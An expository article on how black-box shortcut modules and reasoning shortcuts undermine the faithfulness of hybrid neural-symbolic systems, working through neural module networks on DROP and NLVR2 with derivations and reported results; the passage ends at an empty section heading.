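# Black-box shortcut modules in hybrid neural-symbolic systems and their effect on interpretability

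## What a hybrid system is and what counts as a shortcut

A hybrid neural-symbolic system is software that combines neural networks with parts a person can read. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. It works well on photographs and prose, but people can't interpret its numbers. The readable parts may be programs, logical rules, equations or concepts with ordinary names. In most designs, the networks handle perception and the readable parts do the reasoning, so a person can read those parts to see why the system gave an answer.

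Hybrid neural-symbolic systems vary widely in design. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) reviews older designs that chain small specialised networks together and recent ones in which a language model writes a program or calls tools to examine an image.

Many of these systems also contain a shortcut module, an opaque component that can produce the final answer without the readable parts. During training, the shortcut can learn the task instead of the readable parts. The program or concepts remain visible either way, and a correct answer is weak evidence about whether the shortcut or the readable parts learned the task.

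### One program, step by step

Neural module networks, a design from 2016, are a convenient example because every piece has a name. Suppose the system must decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of an image. It needs to count the dogs and the black dogs. The program for the second count is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`.

A parser, the component that translates the sentence into a program, writes that line. An encoder, a neural network, turns raw text or images into vectors (lists of numbers) that all later parts use. In the version studied in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020), an object detector first proposes boxes around things in the image, and the encoder then produces a vector for each box and each word.

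The modules are components with one stated job each, and they run from the inside out. `find` takes the vector for "dogs" and gives every box a probability of containing a dog. `filter` takes those probabilities and the vector for "black", and should leave high values only on the boxes with black dogs. `count` turns the resulting probabilities into a number. If the image has two dogs and one is black, `find` should mark two boxes, `filter` should keep one, and `count` should return 1.

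"Should" matters here. `find` and `filter` are themselves small neural networks, and their names record what the designers hoped they would do.

### Why a readable program looked like an explanation

For some years researchers described neural module networks as interpretable because of their structure. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) pointed out that nobody had tested this claim on people, and they ran such a test. Their network, Stack-NMN, picks a module at each step by assigning weights to all of them and averaging the results. This lets it learn which modules to choose from answers alone, though the researchers also trained a version on "expert layouts", correct module sequences supplied in advance. They compared Stack-NMN with MAC, which also works in steps and attends to particular words and image regions but has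 no named modules.

Human evaluators rated how clearly they understood the intermediate steps on a scale from 1 to 4. Stack-NMN scored 3.47 with expert layouts and 3.33 without, while MAC scored 2.46. These ratings suggest that Stack-NMN's structure made its steps easier to understand.

In the other, harder test, evaluators saw the steps but not the answer and had to guess whether the network had got the question right. Half the examples were failures, so blind guessing would score 50%. Evaluators guessed right 62.5% of the time with the Stack-NMN trained without layouts, 54.5% with the expert-layout version, which they had rated clearest, and 56.5% with MAC. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the ranking is uncertain, and the result for the expert-layout version is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Hu and colleagues suspected that the network had learned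 to imitate the layouts it was shown, and that the imitation "may not actually be how it is solving the problem".

This is the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it clear and sensible, which is what the 1-to-4 ratings measure. It is faithful if the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. Accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is separate from both. The guessing test is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since people could misread a faithful trace.

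Subramanian and colleagues used a more direct measure, which they call module-wise faithfulness. It measures how closely each module's output matches what its stated job should produce. For images, annotators drew the correct boxes for each module on 536 examples. A module gets credit when it gives a probability above 0.5 to a box that sufficiently overlaps an annotated one. The resulting F1 score combines the share of marked boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module marked. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For text, where modules spread probability over the words of a passage, the score is a cross-entropy, which grows as less probability lands on the correct words, so lower is better. The researchers supplied correct programs while scoring so that a parser's mistakes would not count against the modules.

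This measure checks whether the output of `find` is right, but not whether `count` depends on that output. A module could produce perfect boxes even if nothing downstream uses them.

### Why right answers do not guarantee right steps

Researchers usually train these networks with end-task supervision, which rewards only the final answer, not the intermediate steps. They do this because answers are cheaper to collect than bounding boxes for every module on every image.

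In the running example, the only training signal is the correct count, 1. Suppose `find` marks only the black dog and `filter` passes the result along unchanged. The count is still 1, so training doesn't correct either module. Over many images, most wrong behaviours would eventually produce a wrong count, but this one never would on questions that ask only how many black dogs there are, because `find` already selects just the black dogs.

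The encoder mixes information between neighbouring words, so the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" may already carry the colour, which makes it easy for `find` to do the filtering as well. Subramanian and colleagues show a network that correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false even though `find` missed one of the dogs. They attribute the miss to `find` and `filter` having collapsed into one. The parser was not at fault, because the program was correct, but a person reading that program would have wrongly assumed that `find[dogs]` found all the dogs.

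### How the readable part can fail

Sometimes the system skips its intermediate steps. In the text version of the network above, the parser can choose a module that returns an answer directly, so `find` and `filter` never run. Models that predict named concepts before the final label can have a similar shortcut, called a sidechannel, which carries information from the input to the prediction without passing through the concepts.

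In other cases the readable part runs, but another component has already done the computation assigned to it. For example, `find` may also do the filtering meant for `filter`, or an encoder may determine the answer before any module starts.

Even when every part runs in order and no path leads around the symbols, the symbols can mean something other than their names suggest. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, although it requires no shortcut module. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) informally defines it as accurate predictions that comply with the system's rules but rest on wrongly assigned concepts.

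### Two swapped bits

A clear example uses two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network classifies each image as a 0 or a 1, and a fixed, fully readable rule computes the label from the two results. Suppose the network swaps the digits, calling every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0.

| True digits | Correct label | Digits after the swap | Label from the rule |
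|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Let β be the rule that computes the label from the digits, and α the map from true digits to reported ones. A reasoning shortcut is any α other than the identity for which β(α(c)) = β(c) on every digit combination c in the training data. If one network classifies the two images separately, there are only four possible maps. Two of them send both digits to the same value and so get some labels wrong. The other two are the correct map and the swap, which gets every digit wrong but still produces the right labels. If a network instead classifies the pair as a whole, it can map each of the four true pairs to either of the two pairs with the same label. That gives 16 maps that fit the data, 15 of which are shortcuts.

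Training does not favor the correct concepts over a shortcut that fits the labels equally well. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues ran the two-image task 20 times. All 20 runs learned the labels, but 11 learned the swap. On a four-bit XOR, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports 50% concept accuracy for every model tested.

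Most systems of this kind are confident whether they have learned the digits correctly or swapped them, because they treat the digits as independent of each other and so cannot represent uncertainty between the two readings. To represent it, such a model would have to give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each for every digit. That puts a quarter on each of the four pairs and a half on each label, so the model would no longer predict the labels correctly. Van Krieken and colleagues did get a model to split its probability evenly between (0,1) and (1,0) when the digits differed, but they had to drop the independence assumption and change the training objective.

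Some rules allow more shortcuts than others. If the label is the sum of the two digits, a network that swaps 0 and 1 gets 2 for 0 + 0, and training penalizes the error. But addition rules out shortcuts only when there are enough examples. Marconato and colleagues give a training set with just two, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes a cruder shortcut, in which a network complies with "if P then Q" by never reporting P.

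The practical worry is that a network that has learned a shortcut may be reused with a different rule. In a driving example from Marconato and colleagues, the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two always stops correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is a red light that isn't there. If the same network is used in an ambulance, with a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency, it mistakes people in the road for a red light and drives on.

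Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding whether a set of rules excludes every shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. They also showed that ruling out swaps between two concept values, such as 0 and 1 above, is necessary but not sufficient to exclude every shortcut.

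Training also does not always produce the shortcuts that the rules permit, so a count of possible shortcuts predicts the actual ones poorly. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) trained standard models on arithmetic with digit images and found 94 shortcuts, all at a product of zero. If one factor is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the label carries no information about that other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the shortcuts moved to 7. No shortcuts appeared at twelve other answers where the theory also allowed an ambiguity.

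Most remedies require labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes anchoring concepts to prototypes, a few labelled examples of each, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit is enough to resolve the ambiguity in a digit-sum task. Relying on so few labels assumes that the encoder gives images of the same concept similar vectors, which is reasonable for digits but less so for street scenes. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor direct concept labels removed all shortcuts on a benchmark of real driving images.

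The most obvious repair for a system with a shortcut module is to remove the module. This forces information through the readable symbols but, as the swapped bits show, does not determine what those symbols mean.

### What to ask of each system

What the opaque part can do depends heavily on the information it receives. A `count` module can recognise a dog directly if it receives the image vectors as well as the probabilities from `find` and `filter`, but not if it receives only the probabilities. Similarly, a sidechannel can replace the concepts only to the extent that it carries the same information.

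If the opaque part trains jointly with the rest of the system, the system tends to rely on whichever path reduces the error fastest, and the readable parts receive little correction. A component trained beforehand and then frozen cannot adapt in this way, but it may already be able to produce the answer without the readable parts.

The way researchers measured use deserves particular suspicion because different tests can disagree. They can compare intermediate outputs with human annotations, alter an intermediate output and see whether the answer changes, or remove a component and retrain. A bit whose meaning has been swapped fails the comparison with annotations, but it passes the alteration test because flipping it also flips the label, as it would if the bit meant what its name suggests.

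Finally, removing the opaque part or doing without it usually lowers accuracy. In the 2018 comparison, MAC answered 98.9% of questions correctly, against 96.5% for Stack-NMN with expert layouts and 93.0% without them. Sometimes it also requires more annotation, or leaves the system unable to handle questions that no combination of the readable parts can express.

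## A question-answering network with a module that answers directly

Subramanian and colleagues tested how a shortcut module affects the readable modules around it in Text-NMN, the text version of the neural module network. They trained the network once with `extract-answer`, a module that picks the answer directly from the passage, and once without it, then compared the readable modules of both networks with human annotations.

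### The network and its extra module

Text-NMN answers questions about football reports and historical passages from the DROP dataset. Many of the questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019) designed most of the modules in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. One of their examples is "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", for which the program is `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find)))`. `find` should mark every field goal in the passage, and `filter` should keep those from the second quarter. `find-max-num` then selects the one with the largest number attached, and `relocate` moves from that field goal to the player who kicked it. Each module gives the words of the passage probabilities that add up to 1.

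The encoder is BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. It reads the question and passage together. The parser, another neural network, writes the program one module at a time. It has to learn this mostly by trial and error, because DROP supplies answers but no programs.

Most of the readable modules are simple. `find` gives each passage word a score by combining its vector with the vectors of the relevant question words, using one learned list of weights. `find-max-num` has no weights of its own and uses those of `find-num`, which links words to nearby numbers.

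`extract-answer` is a small neural network that gives each passage word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. It takes BERT's vectors as input and doesn't use the outputs of `find` and `filter`, so a program can consist of `extract-answer` alone. It can only copy from the passage, so it can give the number of touchdowns only if the passage states it.

Such a module is added because the readable modules cannot answer many DROP questions. "Who caught the most touchdown passes?" requires a separate count for each player, which no combination of the 2019 modules can produce. On a subset of questions that their modules could handle, Gupta and colleagues' network scored 77.4 F1, slightly higher than MTMSN, an opaque network, which scored 76.5. (F1 here measures the overlap between the words in the predicted and correct answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.) On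 the full development set, with a module for addition and subtraction added, their network scored 65.4 and MTMSN scored 72.8.

There was also some reason to think that an opaque module could help the readable ones. When Gupta and colleagues trained on questions that the modules couldn't express, the modules adapted to produce the answers anyway and got worse at their intended jobs. A module that took over those questions might have prevented this. Gupta and colleagues still expected such a module to do more harm than good, and warned that without labelled programs, a network would be hard to steer away from what they called a "black-box shortcut module". Three of them helped test the idea the following year.

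### How training divides credit between programs

Subramanian and colleagues give three objections to `extract-answer`. First, it explains nothing, since the program shows only that the module ran. Second, the readable modules get no training whenever the parser chooses it. Third, `extract-answer` needs vectors that already point to the answer, so the encoder learns to reason internally, in a form that nobody can read.

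The lack of explanation is true by design. The other two objections follow from the way these networks learn, under certain conditions.

Training considers several programs for each question. For a question q with correct answer y*, the parser gives each program z a probability p(z|q). Running z then gives the correct answer some probability p(y*|z). The objective that Gupta and colleagues print is the total probability of the correct answer over all programs:

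J = Σ p(y*|z) · p(z|q)

There are too many possible programs to add up, so a beam search approximates the sum. It builds programs piece by piece and keeps only the four most probable.

Suppose that training maximizes the logarithm of J, as is usual. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's weights, is then

∇ log J = Σ w(z) · [∇ log p(y*|z) + ∇ log p(z|q)], where w(z) = p(y*|z) · p(z|q) / J

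This follows from dividing the gradient of J by J, because the gradient of a positive quantity equals that quantity times the gradient of its logarithm. The weight w(z) is the program's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the correct answer.

For example, a question might have two candidate programs, `extract-answer` and one composed of `find` and other readable modules. The parser scores each program at 0.5. `extract-answer` gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and the composed program gives it 0.1.

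| Program | Parser's probability | Probability of correct answer | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `extract-answer` | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Composed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

`find` appears only in the composed program, so training multiplies its gradient by that program's weight, 0.14. Without `extract-answer`, the composed program would be the only candidate and its weight would be 1, about seven times as large. The readable modules can therefore be undertrained even when the parser hasn't settled on the direct program.

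The encoder feeds both programs. Its gradient is a mixture in which `extract-answer` has a weight of 0.86, so training mostly favors changes that make the answer easy to extract directly from the vectors. This is the argument for thinking that reasoning happens inside the encoder.

The parser also moves each program's probability towards its weight, so `extract-answer` becomes more probable. If the parser's probabilities reach 0.8 for `extract-answer` and 0.2 for the composed program while the modules stay the same, the weights become 0.96 and 0.04. If the composed program drops out of the four candidates, its modules learn nothing from that question.

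The weights overstate the imbalance a little, because a program with a low probability of answering correctly has more room to improve. If a single logistic score determined each program's answer probability, the gradient of log p(y*|z) with respect to that score would be 1 − p(y*|z), or 0.4 for `extract-answer` and 0.9 for the composed program. Multiplying by the weights gives about 0.34 and 0.13, so `extract-answer` still dominates, but by about 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

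The formula favors whichever program is better at the start, and `extract-answer` has two likely advantages early in training. BERT's vectors are already informative, while a composed program needs several new modules to work at once. A one-module program also takes fewer decisions to write. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studies a parser for a different task, in which short programs can start out with probabilities orders of magnitude higher than long ones because every extra decision multiplies the probability by another fraction. In the paper's example, a wrong program that happens to give the right result starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one and receives about 99% of the gradient. The paper proposes a rule that gives all successful programs more nearly equal weight. Fully equal weights would raise the composed program's share in the earlier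 example from 0.14 to 0.5.

How well the derivation fits the experiment depends on the training objective. Gupta and colleagues print J without a logarithm. If they trained with J as printed, each program's gradient is multiplied by the product in the table, 0.30 or 0.05, instead of by the weight. The ratio is still 6 to 1, but a question has less influence on training when no program answers it well. *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021) compares the two forms on another program-writing task and reports that it was hard to get training to converge without the logarithm. Subramanian and colleagues print no objective of their own, but they present Text-NMN as an extension of the 2019 network, so the derivation applies if they kept its training method.

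For questions with a labelled program, Gupta and colleagues drop the sum over programs and train the parser to write the labelled program and the modules to answer with it. Their labelling patterns produce only readable programs, so an added `extract-answer` module would get no credit on those questions.

### A score for the modules

To find out whether the readable modules did suffer, Subramanian and colleagues annotated 215 questions from DROP's development set with the correct program and the passage spans that each module should select. The cross-entropy score for a module is

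I = −Σ log(probability on span i)

The sum runs over the correct spans, and the probability on a span is the total over its words.

Suppose a passage mentions two field goals, one of 19 yards and one of 36. A `find` module that puts 0.5 on one and 0.4 on the other scores −(log 0.5 + log 0.4) = 1.61, using natural logarithms. A module that puts 0.97 on the 36-yard field goal and 0.01 on the 19-yard one scores 4.64, nearly all of it from the 0.01.

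The best possible score is zero only when there is one correct span. A module has one unit of probability to distribute, so with two correct spans its best option is to put 0.5 on each, which scores 1.39. With five spans, the best possible score is 8.05. This makes it risky to compare different modules, since `find` often has several spans to mark and `find-max-num` usually has one. It is also risky to compare averages over different sets of questions. Comparing two networks on the same annotations avoids the problem.

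### What happened without extract-answer

Removing the module improved the overall score from 9.5 to 6.9 and lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. Every group of modules improved.

| Measure | With `extract-answer` | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 (higher is better) | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Overall faithfulness (lower is better) | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| `find` | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| `filter` | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| `relocate` | 3.5 | 1.3 |
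| `find-max-num` and `find-min-num` | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| `find-num` and `find-date` | 9.9 | 8.5 |

`find` improved most in absolute terms. If `relocate` usually has a single correct span, the fall in its score from 3.5 to 1.3 means the typical probability on that span rose from about 3% to about 27%, which still leaves most of the probability elsewhere.

Subramanian and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant (p < 0.001) with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two networks' scores on individual questions and checks how often a difference as large as the observed one appears by chance. The test accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, and a network trained from different random starting weights could score differently.

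The result fits the prediction that `extract-answer` leaves the readable modules undertrained. It also suggests that the harm from this lost training outweighed any protection `extract-answer` gave them by handling questions they couldn't express.

The score misses part of what a user of the network would lose. The scoring supplies the correct program, so it measures how `find` behaves even on questions where the parser would have chosen `extract-answer` and a user would have seen no intermediate steps. Subramanian and colleagues don't report how often the parser made that choice, or which kinds of question account for the lost 2.7 points of F1. Without that breakdown, we can't tell whether `extract-answer` mainly handled questions that the readable modules can't express, or replaced readable steps that should have worked on questions like the field-goal example.

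### Labels for programs and for module outputs

Removing `extract-answer` lowers accuracy, so Subramanian and colleagues also tried giving the network more guidance by supplying programs for 4,000 training questions. They did this using patterns from the 2019 work that match common phrasings. For example, a question that begins "How many yards was the longest touchdown" gets the program `find-num(find-max-num(find))`.

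Gupta and colleagues then added labels for the outputs of two modules, `find-num` and `find-date`, also using simple rules. For a question about the longest or shortest touchdown, they located every occurrence of "touchdown" in the passage and assumed that `find-num` should output the number nearest to each one. The labels contain mistakes, but they give the network information about all the touchdowns, whereas the answer covers only one.

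| Training | Answer F1 | Overall faithfulness | `find` | `filter` | `relocate` | `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | `find-num`, `find-date` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program labels only | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Program and module-output labels | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Program labels, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 10.6 |

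Labels for module outputs improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 with no loss of accuracy. `find` improved from 13.7 to 7.6 even though it received no labels, probably because `find-num` works from its output. `find-num` can spread its probability over the lengths of all the touchdowns only if `find` marks all of them, so correcting `find-num` also corrects `find`.

The benefit was much larger on a test of generalization. Subramanian and colleagues trained on questions that need a maximum or a "greater than" comparison and tested on questions that need a minimum or a "less than" comparison. They supplied the correct programs throughout, so the parser did not affect the results. Answer F1 was 32.3 without module-output labels and 78.3 with them. This fits the modules' design. `find-min-num` has no weights to learn beyond those of `find-num`, so it can work without training on minimum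 questions if `find` marks every field goal. If `find` has learned to mark only the longest, `find-min-num` cannot pick out the shortest. On images, by contrast, the more faithful networks in the same paper did not generalize better.

The effect of program labels alone is harder to assess. They gave higher accuracy than either network without labels (65.3 against 63.5 and 60.8), but their faithfulness score of 11.2 is worse than both 9.5 and 6.9. Subramanian and colleagues don't state whether the networks with program labels contained `extract-answer`, so the fair comparison is with 9.5 if they did and 6.9 if they didn't. The scores therefore don't establish that program labels damage the modules. The labelling patterns may also have had an effect, since several cover questions about the longest or shortest event, which are the most likely to train `find` to mark too little.

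Someone has to study the questions and write the rules that produce these labels, and the rules only cover questions with familiar wording. The 2019 network needed few labels. It had programs for 2,000 of its 20,000 training questions and module outputs for 1,000. But these labels were not enough to train the modules well, and Gupta and colleagues also added a training term that rewards modules such as `find-num` for choosing numbers within ten words of the event. Without this term, a version with a smaller encoder fell from 73.1 to 57.3 F1, and training the BERT version failed altogether.

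### Taking the sorting modules away

The third row of the table comes from an experiment that removed the sorting and comparison modules. Without `find-max-num`, the program for the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to do the sorting as well. Subramanian and colleagues therefore expected faithfulness to fall. They show one example in which `find`, trained this way, misses a two-yard touchdown run.

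They write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4", which does not match the obvious reading of their table. Lower scores are better, so 8.4 is an improvement on 11.2, the score of the network with program labels and all its modules. It is a deterioration only from 6.5, the score of the network that also had module-output labels. Every individual module's score is also worse than in the 6.5 network, and all except `relocate` are better than in the 11.2 network.

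The simplest explanation is that the network without sorting modules also had module-output labels, and that the table's layout obscures this. That would support the claim that sorting modules protect `find`. But if the row should be read as its position suggests, the result would be evidence against the claim. The row also includes a score for `find-max-num` and `find-min-num`, which this network was supposed to lack. The argument about missing modules is plausible, but these numbers are weak support for it.

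### Does the encoder really reason internally?

Subramanian and colleagues measured the modules' outputs but did not examine BERT's vectors, so the claim that `extract-answer` trains the encoder to reason internally is an inference. Undertraining alone could explain the difference between 9.5 and 6.9, because if `find` gets a seventh of the gradient, it will probably perform worse whatever the encoder does.

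The design of `extract-answer` does provide some support. It scores each passage word using that word's vector, and it has no other step that could compare one field goal with another. If it correctly picks the kicker of the longest field goal, that player's vector must already have marked him as the answer, and only BERT could have put that information there. BERT may have compared the distances, or it may have used a cue that tends to accompany the right answer, such as a sentence's position in the report, which would hardly count as reasoning.

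A network without `extract-answer` provides more evidence. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) used the same annotations and found that on questions about the longest field goal, `find` marked only the longest one, which left `find-max-num` with only one candidate. They concluded that the network was performing the maximum operation inside its parameters.

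Like `extract-answer`, `find` scores each passage word using only that word's vector and the question's. It can't compare two distances, so the selection must have started in BERT, again through either a comparison or a cue. This strengthens the 2020 case for hidden computation in the encoder and means that such computation doesn't require a shortcut module.

The formula for `find-max-num` may even make `find` less faithful. The module calculates the probability that each number would be the largest of three drawn at random from its input. Suppose `find` correctly gives each of four field goals a probability of a quarter. The correct answer then gets a probability of 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58, which is the chance that three draws include the longest field goal. If `find` marks only the longest field goal, the correct answer gets a probability of 1. Training on answers therefore favors the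 unfaithful version of `find` on these questions.

Counting questions don't necessarily prevent this, even though "How many field goals were scored?" requires finding all of them. BERT gives the words "field goal" a different vector in each question, so `find` can behave one way for counting and another for maxima. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by pairing questions that share a step, such as "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and a constructed question, "What were the field goals?", which needs no labeled answer. They penalized the network when `find` gave different outputs for the two. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, taken in both directions.

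On a set of 23,215 questions that the modules could handle, combining this source of pairs with others improved the faithfulness score from 46.3 without pairs to 13.0 (lower is better). It also raised answer F1 from 70.3 to 73.5, compared with 72.8 for the opaque MTMSN. These faithfulness scores can't be compared directly with the 2020 network's 11.2, because the networks were trained on a different selection of questions.

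A smaller experiment, limited to maximum, minimum and counting questions, shows that the network can easily satisfy such a constraint without becoming much more faithful. Without pairing, it scored 82.1 F1 on maximum and minimum questions but 36.2 on counting, with a faithfulness score of 110.4 (lower is better). Pairing only maximum and counting questions barely helped, leaving faithfulness at 99.2. The network could satisfy the penalty by marking just the longest field goal for the constructed question too. When minimum questions were added to the pairs, the same output no longer worked for all three types. Faithfulness improved to 25.9 and counting F1 rose to 58.8.

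Pairing also helped the network with combinations of modules it had not seen in training. On questions that require filtering before taking a maximum or minimum, F1 rose from 55.6 to 62.3, and to 71.5 when the researchers supplied the correct programs. In *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language*, a dissertation that covers this line of work, Gupta (2021) concludes that training a modular structure on answers alone does not produce the intended division of labour.

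No one appears to have repeated the comparison with and without `extract-answer`. A student project, *COMP6248 Reproducability Challenge NMN Drop for Reasoning Over Text*, set out to reproduce the 2019 network, which doesn't contain the module. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning over Text* (Saha et al.) reports that a later modular system, trained on answers alone, beat the earlier network by 32% on DROP questions with numerical answers. That figure measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the modules did their stated jobs.

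A more direct test would freeze the two encoders from the 2020 experiment and train the same small classifier on each to identify, for example, the longest field goal from its vector alone. If the classifier did better on the encoder trained with `extract-answer`, that would be evidence that the module had moved reasoning into the encoder, beyond what BERT already does for `find`. A second test would train `extract-answer` on vectors from a frozen encoder, so that it could still reduce the training signal reaching the readable modules but could not change the encoder. If `find` then scored as badly as before, undertraining would be enough to explain the damage.

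## A counting module that does other modules' work

The parser can choose `extract-answer` instead of the readable modules. A shortcut can also occur inside a readable program, under the name of an ordinary step. Subramanian and colleagues studied this case in Visual-NMN, the image version of their network, where the step is `count`.

Visual-NMN works on NLVR2, a dataset in which the network must judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Its encoder is LXMERT, a pretrained model that reads the sentence together with 36 proposed boxes per image and mixes information between all the words and boxes. The network has no parser and is instead given a program for each sentence, along with the words each module should attend to. The researchers generated the programs from crowdworkers' step-by-step breakdowns of the sentences. The programs are largely correct, so errors in them can't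 explain most of the modules' mistakes.

`count` appears in every program. Even "there is a dog" becomes a count followed by a check that the result is at least 1. The outputs of `find` and `filter` therefore affect the answer only through `count`, which the researchers built in three ways.

### Layer-count, Sum-count and Graph-count

Layer-count receives each box's vector vᵢ and the probability pᵢ that `filter` or `find` gave the box. It multiplies each vector by its probability, sums the results, and passes the total through two small neural networks with a normalization step between them. The output is a single non-negative number.

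Suppose `find` and `filter` have learned nothing and give every box a probability of 0.5. The total is then half the sum of all the box vectors, which is a constant multiple of their average. LXMERT has already mixed the sentence into those vectors, so their average may contain enough information to estimate the correct count without `find` or `filter`.

Layer-count is also poorly suited to counting by adding up marked boxes. If two identical dogs each get a probability of 1, the total is twice what one dog would give, but the normalization step rescales vectors to a standard size and removes most of that difference. In *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018) describe a similar problem in networks whose box weights always add up to 1. A picture of one cat and a picture with two copies of that cat produce the same averaged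 vector. A module like this therefore has to get the number from what the vectors contain.

Sum-count, at the other extreme, ignores the vectors and adds the probabilities, so it has no parameters to learn. But it counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object, and if three overlapping boxes cover the same dog at 90% each, it counts 2.7 dogs.

Graph-count, which Zhang and colleagues designed to make counting more accurate, corrects for overlapping boxes without using the vectors. Suppose two boxes cover dog A exactly, a third covers dog B, and all three have a probability of 1. The module links every box to every box, including itself, and gives each link a strength equal to the product of the two boxes' probabilities. The three boxes have nine links, each with a strength of 1, so the square root of the total strength is 3, the number of boxes.

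To count dogs rather than boxes, the module removes links between overlapping boxes. The two boxes on dog A lose their links to each other, and every box loses its link to itself. Four links remain, all between dog A and dog B. Because dog A has two boxes, each of these links counts half, for a total of 2. The module then restores each box's link to itself, at half strength for the two on dog A, which adds 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. The total is 4, and its square root is 2, the number of dogs.

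In practice, boxes overlap partially and probabilities fall between 0 and 1. Graph-count handles this by passing the overlaps and products through learned curves that start at 0, end at 1 and never decrease. A curve that stays flat near 0 makes a box with a probability of 5% count for almost nothing. The version in Visual-NMN has fewer than 300 parameters.

### What `find` and `filter` learn from each version

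Training adjusts a box's probability according to how the count would change if that probability rose a little. For Sum-count, where c = Σ pᵢ, the answer is the same for every box:

∂c/∂pᵢ = 1

Training raises every box's probability when the count is too low and lowers them all when it is too high. The error on a single image doesn't identify the wrong box, but over many images, boxes with black dogs go with higher counts and other boxes don't, so `filter` can learn the difference. Sum-count has no weights, so any correction has to go to the modules below it or to the encoder.

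For Layer-count, write g for the two small networks, so that c = g(Σ pᵢvᵢ). Then

∂c/∂pᵢ = ∇g · vᵢ

Raising the probability on a real dog can raise the count, lower it or barely change it, depending on the current weights of g. Training can also reduce the error by changing g without changing the probabilities. Graph-count behaves more like Sum-count here, because Zhang and colleagues chose its curves so that a higher probability should never lower the count.

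The signal is even weaker in NLVR2, because the label is only true or false. If "there are at least two dogs" is true, the label doesn't distinguish a count of 2 from a count of 5. To train on such labels at all, Visual-NMN turns each count into a bell curve over the whole numbers up to 72 and calculates the probability that the comparison holds.

Even a perfect `count` can't stop `find` from doing the filtering too, since the count comes out the same either way.

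### The colour that leaks through the encoder

The encoder makes this easy. As with "black dogs", the vector for "car" in "red car" may already encode the colour, even if `find` attends only to the word "car".

Subramanian and colleagues show a similar mistake with a sentence containing both "llamas" and "eating". `find[llamas]` marked none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating and there weren't any.

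The box vectors may leak even more than the word vectors. In the formula printed for `find`, a box's score is a weighted sum of the entries in the word vector and the box vector. The word vector is the same for every box, so it adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect whether a car scores higher than a tree. If the printed formula is complete, the choice between boxes depends entirely on the box vectors, which LXMERT computed after reading the whole sentence.

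The proposed fix zeroes out every word the module isn't supposed to attend to, so LXMERT computes the module's input from the remaining words. For `find[car]`, LXMERT receives the photographs and the word "car" but not "red". The researchers call the resulting representations decontextualized. With them, `find[llamas]` selected the right boxes in the example above. The fix presumably requires running LXMERT separately for different modules, and it discards context that may help with an ambiguous word.

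The other remedy is to pre-train `find` and `filter` on GQA, a different dataset of questions about photographs that includes programs and annotated objects. Subramanian and colleagues took questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose programs need only these two modules, and labelled each proposed box. A box was positive if its overlap with a correct box (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeded 0.75, and negative if the overlap was below 0.25. Pre-training rewarded correct answers, high probabilities on positive boxes and low probabilities on negative boxes. The later training on NLVR2 used no box labels.

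### Accuracy and faithfulness on NLVR2

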